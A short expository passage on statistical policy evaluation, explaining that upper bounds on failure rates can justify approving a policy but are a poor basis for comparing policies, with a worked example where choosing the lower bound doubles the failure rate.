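A valid upper bound can still justify approving a policy if the bound is below the permitted failure rate. Such bounds are a poor basis for comparing policies, since they depend on the amount of data as well as the risk. For instance, a familiar policy with a true failure rate of 2 per cent might have a bound of 3 per cent, while a new policy with a true rate of 1 per cent has a bound of 5 per cent because the log contains little like it. Choosing the policy with the lower bound would double the failure rate.
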